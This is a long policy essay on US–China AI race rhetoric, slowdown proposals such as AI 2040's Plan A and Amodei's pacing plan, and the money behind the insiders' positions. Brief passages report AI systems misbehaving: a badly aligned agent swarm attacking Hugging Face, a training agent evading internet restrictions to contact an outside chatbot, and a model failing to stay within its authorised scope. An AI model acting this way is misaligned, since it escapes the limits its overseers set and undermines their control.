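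But a vice-president who could have dismissed the question had treated a pause as something a government might conceivably do. American officials had been talking about competition with China for years, so there is no reason to think he got the idea from Kokotajlo. His answer shows only that the story didn't stop him from seeing AI as a race.

A single interview reply is weak evidence either way. According to Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously*, Douthat also set existential risk aside when he asked about the drawbacks of AI, so Vance may have had more to say about the endings. Even if the scenario worked as a warning inside the White House, the AI Action Plan released two months later still had the word "race" in its title.

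### The charge that the story teaches the race

The objection that race stories are self-fulfilling applies quite directly to this one. Both governments in the story believe that a country can race to a decisive advantage, which Ó hÉigeartaigh calls a "dangerous fiction". They think small differences in AI will mean critical gaps in military power. An official who had never thought about superintelligence could pick up the idea from the story, along with plans for seizing computing power and bombing data centres.

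A reader made a related criticism in a comment on *AI 2040*, AI Futures Project's announcement of its later plan. He thought the plan assumed, without saying so, that by 2028 political leaders would have adopted the AI safety community's view that AI policy is inseparable from competition with China. He believed politicians see AI and China as completely separate issues. If he is right, safety-minded forecasters would be teaching politicians to connect the two.

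He is probably wrong about Washington, which had made that connection long before the scenario appeared. But he also observed that a government that doesn't believe in superintelligence has no reason to make a deal with China about it. The same belief also makes a race tempting. Halt advocates have this problem too, since they also have to convince governments that superintelligence would be immensely powerful. They can only add that nobody would control it, and officials may not remember both points.

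AI 2027's main defense is that it is a forecast. Its introduction says that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that the goal is accuracy. The scenario repeats the point just before the story splits in two and again at the close of the slowdown ending. AI 2027 also offered thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

That answers anyone who accuses them of wanting a race, but not the charge that the story encourages one, because a forecast can change what people do whether or not its authors recommend anything. The story could also have the opposite effect and frighten the two governments into a treaty. The forecast would then be wrong, which its authors would presumably welcome.

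The AI Futures Project's post *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* addresses misaligned AI, not rivalry between states. The project's fullest response to the complaint about race stories was to write a scenario in which the race stops.

### From a forecast to a plan

In October 2025 the team announced in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* that its next big project would set out roughly how the American government should act as AI took off. The team thought many policies sounded sensible in the abstract but stopped seeming so once somebody tried to write a plausible story in which they made the world better.

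In an earlier scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, from early 2026, several American companies are close together in the race. This corrected a simplification in *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain's domestic rivals matter much less than DeepCent. A treaty with China would do little about a close race among American companies.

*AI 2040: Plan A* appeared in July 2026 as a scenario that the AI Futures Project calls "a recommendation, not a prediction." In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Plan A* recommends a deal between all the major powers, with a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Companies in several countries would develop AI slowly and publish almost everything except their models' weights.

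Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text but isn't listed as an author this time, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The scenario begins in much the same world as the earlier story, with AI moving frighteningly fast and American analysts insisting that China would gain a dangerous advantage if America slowed down alone. In this version, the president offers China a joint system of regulation. China accepts because it shares many of the same fears and is losing, so an enforced tie would be an improvement.

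The plan assumes that each government will cheat if it can. It has three steps:

1. The two countries take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies design them and only a few factories make them, so inspectors could check that they go to licensed customers.
2. They find the existing chips. Most are in data centres that are too big to hide, and sales records could help to trace the rest. The authors expect to find 98.5% of them.
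3. They move the chips to data centres that both sides can audit, with monitoring technology that would take a year or two to develop.

China might use the missing 1.5% to train a dangerous military AI in secret. By the scenario's estimate, it would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion this way, which sets a rough deadline for the whole plan. During the early 2030s, both countries raise a shared limit on AI capabilities at the same rate. They stop at about the level of the best human experts and use those systems to work on alignment for roughly ten years. Around 2040, people are confident that the systems are aligned and give them the final say over things like nuclear weapons.

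The treaty also has to cover the economy, since AI would make it grow extremely fast. If America's economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the ratio of America's economy to China's would increase about ninefold in ten years. Plan A therefore confines AI-driven growth to special zones that all the parties monitor.

SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040* lists five options from the scenario, including a verified slowdown (Plan A), an American-led coalition against China (Plan B), a race (Plan D) and a global shutdown (Plan S). The slowdown falls short of the halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want. Alexander's main argument against going too slowly is that treaties break down. New START, the last major nuclear arms treaty between Washington and Moscow, expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He also expects chips and algorithms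 to improve until a dangerous AI no longer needs a data centre that inspectors can find.

Advocates of a halt could answer that these are reasons to restrict research more tightly, since the plan still ends with superintelligence and researchers might not have solved alignment by the deadline. A small laboratory might also find a way to build a dangerous system with few chips, which monitoring data centres wouldn't prevent.

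Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A's authors individually give it a 3–15% chance of happening, and estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, or about 6% each year. If the 3–15% covers only the start of the deal, the chance that it starts and survives ten years intact is about 1.5–8%.

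Friedman objects that a scenario can't test a policy if it assumes the political change the policy depends on. America makes only good decisions in Plan A because its writers decided that it would. This is a fair criticism of a team that had promised to expose the weak points of other people's proposals. The scenario can still test whether China would have reasons to agree and whether either side could get away with cheating. Aschenbrenner skips these questions when he dismisses treaties. The scenario is much less useful for judging whether an American president would make the offer.

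Kokotajlo and his colleagues moved away from the race in their recommendations. The earlier story's hopeful ending had an American victory and a fake treaty, whereas Plan A has a real treaty and keeps the two countries level. In July 2026 Kokotajlo argued that racing to superintelligence would cause five huge problems, from mass unemployment to a third world war, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). He wasn't asking people to give up the benefits, and told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers."

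Their diagnosis has changed much less. They still expect the United States and China to race if nobody intervenes, and other countries have little influence in either story. Plan A uses the fear of losing as a reason for China to sign, so it depends on the race being frightening. This is more constructive than Vance's use of the idea, but an official could accept that the race is frightening and ignore the plan, as American leaders do in the earlier story.

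No public evidence shows that Plan A has influenced either government. The United States and China announced their dialogue on superintelligence about two months after Plan A appeared, but they had been arranging talks since before the summer. Semafor reports that supporters of faster AI development had already criticized Plan A, dismissing the idea that superintelligence would inevitably destroy humanity.

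## The promise to use a lead for slowing down

Plan A needs a treaty before anyone slows down. Aschenbrenner and Amodei have both suggested that the United States could slow down without one by first getting well ahead of China, then giving up part of its lead to work on safety. If that is possible, someone can want America to lead because they want AI development to be careful. Much of the insiders' defence against the charge that they feed the race depends on the promise to use a lead this way.

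Aschenbrenner would "cash in" the lead all at once, by stopping for six months during the intelligence explosion. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei would use it more gradually, by building more carefully behind the buffer that chip controls provide. Aschenbrenner's approach saves the time for the most dangerous period, but a government would have to stop just when it seems to have the most to lose by stopping. Spreading the slowdown out, as Amodei would, risks using up the lead before the danger is greatest.

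### The September plan

On 12 September 2026 Amodei turned the idea into a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, as it did more of the work of building its successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a badly aligned swarm of agents could behave. He added that similar but milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if the attack had been its own.

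Under his plan, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm this. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He says doing such work on 2023 models would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

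The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of access that employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
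3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step at once. Amodei says the steps needn't happen strictly in order.

Amodei combined these steps with measures against China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists limits on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and action against unauthorised distillation. Amodei also wants a crackdown on chip smuggling and thinks the measures could widen America's lead over the next three to five years.

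According to Bauschard, the essay also limits any slowdown in the democracies to the length of American companies' lead over Chinese projects. That lead looks too small for the extra year or two Amodei would like. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wrote in November that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Under his rule, the plan works only if the measures against China widen the lead or China slows down as well.

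He also urges democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", as quoted in NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. This is hard to reconcile with using the lead to slow down, since each month of delay shortens the lead by a month. He presumably means as large as possible after slowing down for safety, but an official who already wants to win could easily leave out that qualification.

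### Asking China to help while holding it back

The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) notes that the essay accepts that global pacing "will require cooperation with China". America can seek cooperation while imposing controls. The controls still leave it some time to be careful if talks fail, and talks could succeed because a country that is behind has a reason to accept limits that also bind the country in front. America could also start slowing down before a treaty, which might persuade Beijing that it was serious.

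In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes his third step as pursuing coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls." If the controls stay in place whatever China does, American negotiators can't offer to lift them in return for China slowing down. If an agreement slowed both countries by six months while the controls delayed China by another twelve, Chinese officials would be agreeing to fall further behind.

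Controls also make inspection harder, because a company that has smuggled its chips or rented them through intermediaries has good reason to hide them from inspectors. China can also retaliate. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told NDTV that Beijing could restrict rare earth exports and that American data centres depend on many Chinese components. China's foreign ministry dismissed the essay as fearmongering.

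In the 1970s, the United States signed arms-control treaties with the Soviet Union while restricting the technology the Soviets could buy. Amodei could fairly cite this as a precedent for negotiating with a country and containing it at the same time. But those treaties left the two sides roughly equal in the weapons they covered, and Amodei doesn't want to offer China parity in AI.

### How long a lead lasts

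If America is 4 months ahead and delays for 6 months, it ends up 2 months behind, but if it starts 18 months ahead, the same delay leaves it 12 months ahead. The other rows below add complications. All the numbers are illustrative and measure the lead in months of progress at the normal pace.

| Starting lead | Safety delay | Complication | Lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 months | None | 2 months behind |
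| 18 months | 6 months | None | 12 months |
| 18 months | 6 months | China advances 1.5 times as fast as normal | 9 months |
| 18 months | 6 months | Distillation recovers half of the remaining lead | 6 months |
| 18 months | 6 months | China steals the newest model's weights | About 0 |

The distillation row is close to an estimate by IFP, a Washington think tank, described in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* IFP calculated that top American labs have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which alone should put them about 13 months ahead. It estimated that Chinese labs recover about 6.5 months of that through distillation.

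American companies are trying to stop this. They now hide their models' full reasoning from users, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. But a customer who uses a model to write software can still see the actions it takes and the code it produces, and can check whether the code works. Chinese labs can train on that, and ChinaTalk thinks they have gained most from American models in agentic coding. Agentic coding is also the ability that matters most for automating AI research.

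Theft is worse because it can happen during the delay. A model that researchers are holding back for safety work is still a file on a server, and it would be very valuable to a rival, so a leader has to secure the weights before pausing. After a theft, America would still have more chips to run its models on, but it might no longer have the better model.

### A margin that never seems large enough

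These dangers give the leader a reason to keep some of the lead in reserve. Estimates of the gap since 2023 range from 4 to 14 months, so a government that thinks it is 12 months ahead could be badly wrong. If it keeps 4 months in case its estimate is wrong and another 6 in case of theft or a Chinese breakthrough, it has 2 months left to use. If tighter chip controls added 6 months to the lead, officials might use them for safety, or they might decide that the stakes had risen and they needed a bigger reserve.

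Putting off a pause also tends to look sensible, because the next model will be more dangerous than the present one and more useful to study. But if AI is speeding up research by then, a month's pause will give up much more progress than it would today. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, a longer lead doesn't make American leaders more willing to pause.

Fear of the rival makes this worse, as it does in *Racing to the Precipice*. People who warn that a Chinese lead would be catastrophic are in effect raising the margin that officials will demand before they slow down. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks treated America's lead as a reason to hurry, estimating it at six to nine months and concluding that "every month counts".

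A lead could still be used to slow down. Legislators could set the delay in advance, so that nobody has to decide during a crisis whether the lead is big enough. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that by November Amodei was arguing that America already had a big enough advantage to take reasonable precautions.

### Whether China would slow down too

ChinaTalk's article questions the assumption that every month of American delay shortens the American lead by a full month. It compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another, because they copy techniques that American labs have already proved and buy training data more cheaply a few months later. If the rider in front slows down, the one behind loses some of the benefit. The article concludes that America may not need an agreement with China to regulate its own companies.

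It considers two ways of slowing down. One is to limit the computing power that companies use, or how far they automate AI research. This would shrink America's lead, though perhaps by less than people expect, because each improvement in AI requires multiplying the computing power. If a 16-fold advantage is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three. American labs would then lose about three months of their lead if they gave up half their computing power, and about six and a half if they gave up three-quarters.

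The other option is for companies to wait longer before releasing new models. According to ChinaTalk, this would probably preserve the true gap and might widen it, since Chinese labs would have less to copy. But ChinaTalk concedes that this isn't pacing, because capabilities would keep growing inside the companies.

China's dependence on American models means that America loses less of its lead during a pause, but it also makes that lead shorter. Suppose half of China's progress comes from following American labs, and the lead is 6.5 months. If the Americans stopped for a year, China would make six months of progress and almost catch up. If America had instead cut off all copying and was 13 months ahead, a year's stop would reduce its lead by the full 12 months, to one month. Either way, a year uses up nearly the whole lead, so supporters of pacing can't count both the longer lead and the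 smaller loss from a pause.

mtslive's essay *America First* makes a similar case for coordination among American labs alone, but calls it speculation. It suggests measuring how much of each foreign model depends on what American models have already shown in public. That measurement would be useful before anyone relied on the argument.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) measures America's lead over China in chips instead of months. He argues that America's real advantage is having about nine times as much computing power. Even if Chinese models became equally good, America could run nine times as many copies of its own, as researchers, workers or, if needed, soldiers. It could therefore lose some of its lead in model quality and still keep an advantage.

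Parrack discusses the objection that China might pool its chips while American companies kept theirs apart. Four American companies with equal shares would each have only 2.25 times the computing power of a single Chinese project. He also considers what would happen if export controls failed. These are serious qualifications, but his argument weakens the idea that every month of America's lead matters. It also makes the promise depend even more on the controls that China most dislikes.

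### Anthropic's own condition

Anthropic has written a version of the promise into its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles the risks of more powerful models. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Transformer covered the change in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

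The change reflects the familiar worry that a more careless rival would take the lead, but that rival could be American. Amodei says American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so the condition for a pause would seldom be met even if the United States had a longer lead over China.

Anthropic's new policy is the clearest case of the promise weakening a commitment to caution. Under the old pledge, whether Anthropic paused depended on the danger and the company's safeguards. Now it also depends on its market position, but the danger is probably greatest when several labs are nearly tied.

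### What the companies did in 2026

Both companies nevertheless paused some of their work that summer. OpenAI suspended one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

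OpenAI went further in September. After an agent in training evaded restrictions on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Later that month, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

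The companies gave incidents, security and inadequate safeguards as their reasons. No public evidence shows that either company first worked out how far behind China was, or said that its lead allowed it to pause. The pauses are evidence against the claim that competition makes every pause impossible. They are much weaker evidence that anyone would use a lead to slow down, because most lasted only weeks and covered part of a company's work. Nobody can measure the gap with China accurately enough to say whether a two-week pause changed it.

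Anthropic's delay in training its next model comes closer to testing this promise. Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage, from November to January to improve its security and alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, and he said it would continue if Anthropic wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. The company was also holding back general releases of new frontier models until it was better at spotting misuse.

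He called the six weeks "very substantial" and compared them with America's lead over China. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead. But Anthropic wasn't using up America's lead, because the other American labs didn't stop. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Anthropic risked its own position among American companies, despite the condition in its scaling policy. This is evidence of its sincerity, but it doesn't show what a government would do with a national lead.

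The slowdown also had limits. The Bulgarian news article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) points out that Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing frontier models after September. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the same month it went public.

### A speed limit in law

In his November essay, Amodei asks Congress for five things: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, with an exemption for safety work. Reuters, as cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*, noted that this is much shorter than the wait Amodei wants the law to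 require.

A 90-day wait would shorten a company's lead by less than 90 days, because the company could still do research with its previous model and would lose only the extra help the new one would have given. The wait would also partly solve the problem of the ever-growing margin, because the company couldn't cancel it whenever a rival got close. The large gap between 14 days and 90 suggests that Amodei thinks competition greatly limits what one company can do alone.

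In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a critic of technology executives' manifestos, doesn't trust the companies to police themselves. He accepts that Amodei is sincere but says his proposals all benefit Anthropic and would change if they hindered it. He is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. He argues that bank supervisors have power because governments place them in banks, whereas an evaluator at an AI lab would earn far less than the employees nearby and might soon apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron.

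That objection is strong against voluntary access, which six METR researchers have had at Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. The objection is weaker against the whole plan, because Amodei asked governments in September to require evaluators at other companies and proposed a law in November. A law would still leave open who pays the evaluators and whether they can order a company to stop.

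Other critics think the plan goes too far. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump after the September essay. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI without discussing how to align the officials who could switch it off.

Bauschard argues that Amodei contradicts himself by warning that advanced AI could escape human control but assuming, when he turns to China, that it will be an obedient weapon. This isn't quite right, because Amodei says Chinese projects would run alignment risks and would threaten democracies militarily if they avoided them. His argument is weaker where he says American companies are "carefully preventing" those risks, because an American company's failure to prevent them prompted his essay.

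The halt advocates say that slowing down isn't enough. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, responded to the November essay by promoting a bill he wrote with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* also reports that some safety experts think Amodei's proposal would not stop the most dangerous advances. If a year or two isn't enough to solve alignment, a lead of any realistic length only postpones the disaster. Amodei replies that careful work can make the risks very small, but he mostly asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz supports much of the proposed law but considers Anthropic's standard of safety "woefully inadequate".

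As of early December 2026, Congress had passed none of this. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the prospects to change when Democrats take control of both houses in January, though Trump could still veto a bill. Amodei also backs three bills to restrain China (MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security). Congress could pass only those three, which would lengthen the lead without committing anyone to use it to slow down.

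Amodei still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". But in the same sentence he says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. He doesn't make that promise conditional on having a lead. He also doesn't say there what evidence would convince the company, or how it would stop without letting the rivals he fears take the lead.

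## Money and institutional interests behind the rhetoric

In November 2026, Amodei asked Congress for a speed limit on self-improving AI, and Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public. Aschenbrenner's investment fund already owned a large stake in the company. China's commerce ministry thought Amodei's call for pacing was a bid for American hegemony, but many Western critics suspect his motive was simply money.

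### Aschenbrenner's fund

Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund in 2024 and named it Situational Awareness, after his essay. According to The Straits Times' *Who is Leopold Aschenbrenner and why is Wall Street watching?*, he had no professional investing experience. International Business Times UK's *Who Is Leopold Aschenbrenner?* reports that his early backers included Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. The fund bought shares in industries that his essay said America would need on a vast scale, such as chips, memory, data centres and electricity.

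Reports disagree about how big Situational Awareness became. Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, citing the Financial Times, says it managed more than $20 billion before the summer of 2026. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*, citing CNBC, gives a peak of $45 billion. The higher figure might include borrowed money, but neither article explains the difference.

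| Date | Size of the fund | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | A few hundred million dollars | International Business Times UK |
| October 2025 | $1.5 billion | Goldman |
| Peak, before the July 2026 sale | More than $20 billion, or $45 billion | Hedgeweek, citing the Financial Times and CNBC respectively |
| After the July 2026 sale | About $10 billion | Hedgeweek |
| November 2026 | More than $10 billion, mostly in private companies | Hedgeweek |

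Aschenbrenner's fund reportedly gained 270% after fees in the first five months of 2026. It had borrowed from banks to enlarge its bets, so when AI shares fell that July, it had to sell most of its public holdings to the investment firm Citadel at a discount. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he made a new $400 million bet within a week. At the end of September, the fund held more than $440 million of shares in SharonAI, an Australian company that provides computing power for AI, and smaller stakes in several similar businesses. SharonAI's shares fell 58% in October, but the filings don't show whether the fund still owned them.

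The fund's most valuable known holding is its stake in Anthropic. Hedgeweek put the stake at about $5 billion, or nearly half the fund, on the day the shares began trading.

An enforced halt to frontier AI would therefore cost Aschenbrenner a lot of money. He needs a race with China less, because his shares also rise when companies build data centres for ordinary commercial reasons. The national project he predicted might even hurt him now. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic lists possible nationalisation among the risks in its prospectus for investors.

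### What Anthropic gains from a tougher China policy

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 each, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Krudy's *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (2026). At that price, Amodei and his six co-founders together held a stake worth nearly $150 billion, according to a Reuters calculation in *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026). A 1% change in the share price changes the value of that stake by about $1.5 billion.

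The policies Amodei recommends would help Anthropic's business in at least three ways. The most obviously helpful is a crackdown on distillation. *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) summarises the prospectus, in which Anthropic warns that copying could let competitors launch cheaper products and make its own less distinctive. Chip controls also limit how many customers Chinese companies can serve with those products.

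The third, less obvious benefit is that if Chinese companies can't buy the best chips, there should be more for American ones. Anthropic has promised to spend nearly $900 billion on computing, so it cares about the price of chips. It acknowledges in the prospectus that export restrictions have already affected who gets them.

Government contracts matter less to Anthropic's income. In July 2025 the company announced a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. By the end of October 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. Even if the Pentagon had paid the full amount in one year, it would have been about a quarter of 1% of that revenue. The contract was probably worth more as a recommendation to other customers.

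Anthropic's debts to its suppliers are a better guide to what it wants. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company owes around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years and can't cancel most of it. That is roughly $45–64 billion a year. At the end of June, Anthropic had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments.

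Anthropic has a financial reason to prefer slowing down together to slowing down alone, and to oppose a permanent halt. If every company stopped training new models for a year, Anthropic could keep selling its existing ones, and its customers would have nothing better to switch to. If it stopped alone, customers could leave for a rival's newer model while Anthropic still had to pay for its computers. A permanent ban would make investors doubt most of the growth they had paid for.

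This is very close to what Amodei recommends. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but won't carry out the rest of the pacing plan unless the whole industry does. He also says that Anthropic's core business plan is to get AI to improve itself, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Amodei can ask for a legal limit on how fast AI improves itself without contradicting that plan, as long as the limit applies to everybody. But a sincere person who believed that stopping alone was useless would recommend the same things, so the match doesn't show whether the business interest or the belief came first.

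The financial pressure on Anthropic to be less careful comes from the founders' own wealth, from employees who own shares, and from the company's need to keep raising money. Outside shareholders can't simply order it to be less careful, because the founders collectively control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters.

### What OpenAI asked for in March 2025

OpenAI made the link between China and its own requests unusually clear. On 13 March 2025 it sent the White House its proposals for the AI Action Plan, warning that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030. It then asked for:

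- federal protection from state AI laws, in return for a voluntary partnership with the government
- the freedom to train models on copyrighted material
- government help with building data centres and power lines
- faster adoption of AI by federal agencies
- export rules that would spread American AI abroad and discourage the use of Chinese systems.

OpenAI warned that the race would effectively be over if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American companies could not. That could be true, since copyright limits that bind only American developers would put them at a disadvantage. But the New York Times had been suing OpenAI over its training data since December 2023, so the company would have wanted looser copyright rules even if China had no AI industry. It would also have wanted relief from state laws regardless of China.

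Anthropic also invoked China in the same consultation, but its requests included a burden on itself, government oversight of testing.

### Access, language and jobs

The insiders could gain influence by talking about China even if they made no money from it. A chief executive who says AI will decide the balance of power has a reason to meet senators and generals. Amodei spoke at the Council on Foreign Relations, and Chhabra testified to the Senate. Aschenbrenner had no official position, but some policymakers in Washington read his essay.

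AI safety insiders can also use China to raise other concerns. Samm Sacks says that mentioning China gets things done in Washington. If so, someone who wants safety tests has good reason to call them national-security tests. But officials can adopt the framing without the ideas behind it, as the Trump administration largely did when it took up the language of a race but not the insiders' theory of superintelligence.

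The labs have hired people who already talk this way, including Chhabra. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, on its board in June 2024. A year later Anthropic appointed Richard Fontaine, the head of CNAS, to the trust that helps choose its directors, so CNAS's reports about Chinese AI come from a think tank whose head has a role in Anthropic's governance. A company can get the advice it wants by hiring people who sincerely believe it, and none of these people needed to change their minds for money.

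Employees can also cite the race as a reason to stay. According to Nolan, Anthropic tells investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that people inside the company share this concern. Those who do need to justify, at least to themselves, why they are helping to build it, and they can answer that somebody worse would build it first. That is a more respectable reason to stay than the share sale, which was due to make thousands of staff millionaires on paper.

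No public survey shows how many people stay for either reason. But employees who reject the argument are more likely to leave, as Kokotajlo and many of his colleagues did at OpenAI. After a few years, most who remain may well believe it, and outsiders could mistake their agreement for a consensus of the best-informed people.

### Three tests of sincerity

With this much at stake, a critic can find a selfish explanation for nearly anything the insiders do. It is more useful to look for behaviour that selfishness wouldn't have predicted:

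- Did the speaker hold the view before having the interest?
- Did the speaker pay for it?
- Does the speaker ask for things that the interest doesn't explain?

In September 2025, Anthropic barred Chinese-owned companies from buying access to its models. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) said that Chinese companies were reaching the models through subsidiaries abroad, and that Chinese law could force those companies to share data with the state. Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) called the ban the first of its kind by an American AI company.

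Amodei had already argued for technology sanctions on China, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) noted. His entente essay came out before DeepSeek's R1 made Chinese competition hard to ignore. But he was running an AI company when he wrote it, so the first test is only partly conclusive.

Banning China-controlled firms does seem to have cost Anthropic money. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) reported a possible loss in the hundreds of millions of dollars. A loss of $200–500 million would have been about 4–11% of the company's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion. The loss estimate is Anthropic's own, and nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

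The ban also benefited Anthropic by making it harder for Chinese labs to buy access to Claude and distil it, and by helping the company in Washington. Chhabra told senators that no other frontier company had gone as far, just after saying that AI companies should put America's national security first. The ban is decent evidence that Anthropic believes what it says about China, but a company that expected to profit from a reputation for patriotism might also have imposed one.

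In February 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. While the government was threatening to cancel Anthropic's contract, Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience accede", according to O'Brien (2026).

The dispute then went through several stages:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
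|---|---|
| February | Trump says he has told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology |
| 4 March | Anthropic receives a letter designating it a supply-chain risk |
| August | A federal court in California rules for Anthropic, finding that the government retaliated against it for speaking out |
| September | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds a second designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one |
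| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |
| 18 November | The government urges the court to refuse |

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) describes the two rulings. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the full court will probably take the case. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government opposes a rehearing.

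Amodei's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the best evidence that his rhetoric isn't just a way to win defence contracts. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) stressed the importance of defeating "our autocratic adversaries" and listed everything his company had done for the military. Someone who used such language only to please the Pentagon would have accepted its terms. Amodei had written a month earlier that democracies should use AI only within limits, and he kept to that position even though it put a contract at risk.

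The refusal's cost to Anthropic is harder to judge. Amodei (2026) said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation left the vast majority of customers unaffected, and revenue kept growing. But he couldn't have been sure of that in February, and Nolan reports that Anthropic still warns investors the dispute could put customers off. The refusal may also have pleased staff and some customers.

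Anthropic's warnings about frontier AI have also worked against the company, so it is too simple to treat them as free advertising. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a think tank aligned with Trump cited the warnings when it backed the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic.

The dispute tells us less about whether America should try to lead. Amodei was resisting his own government's misuse of AI, which suggests that he fears state power in general. Someone could share that fear and still think the race with China is a terrible idea.

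Anthropic's interests explain part of Amodei's June 2026 proposal for binding tests that would let the government block unsafe models, including Anthropic's own. A large company can afford audits more easily than a small one, and a careful company gains if the law makes its rivals careful too. Amodei made the proposal only after Anthropic had reached the frontier, although he says he waited because nobody knew enough to write good rules.

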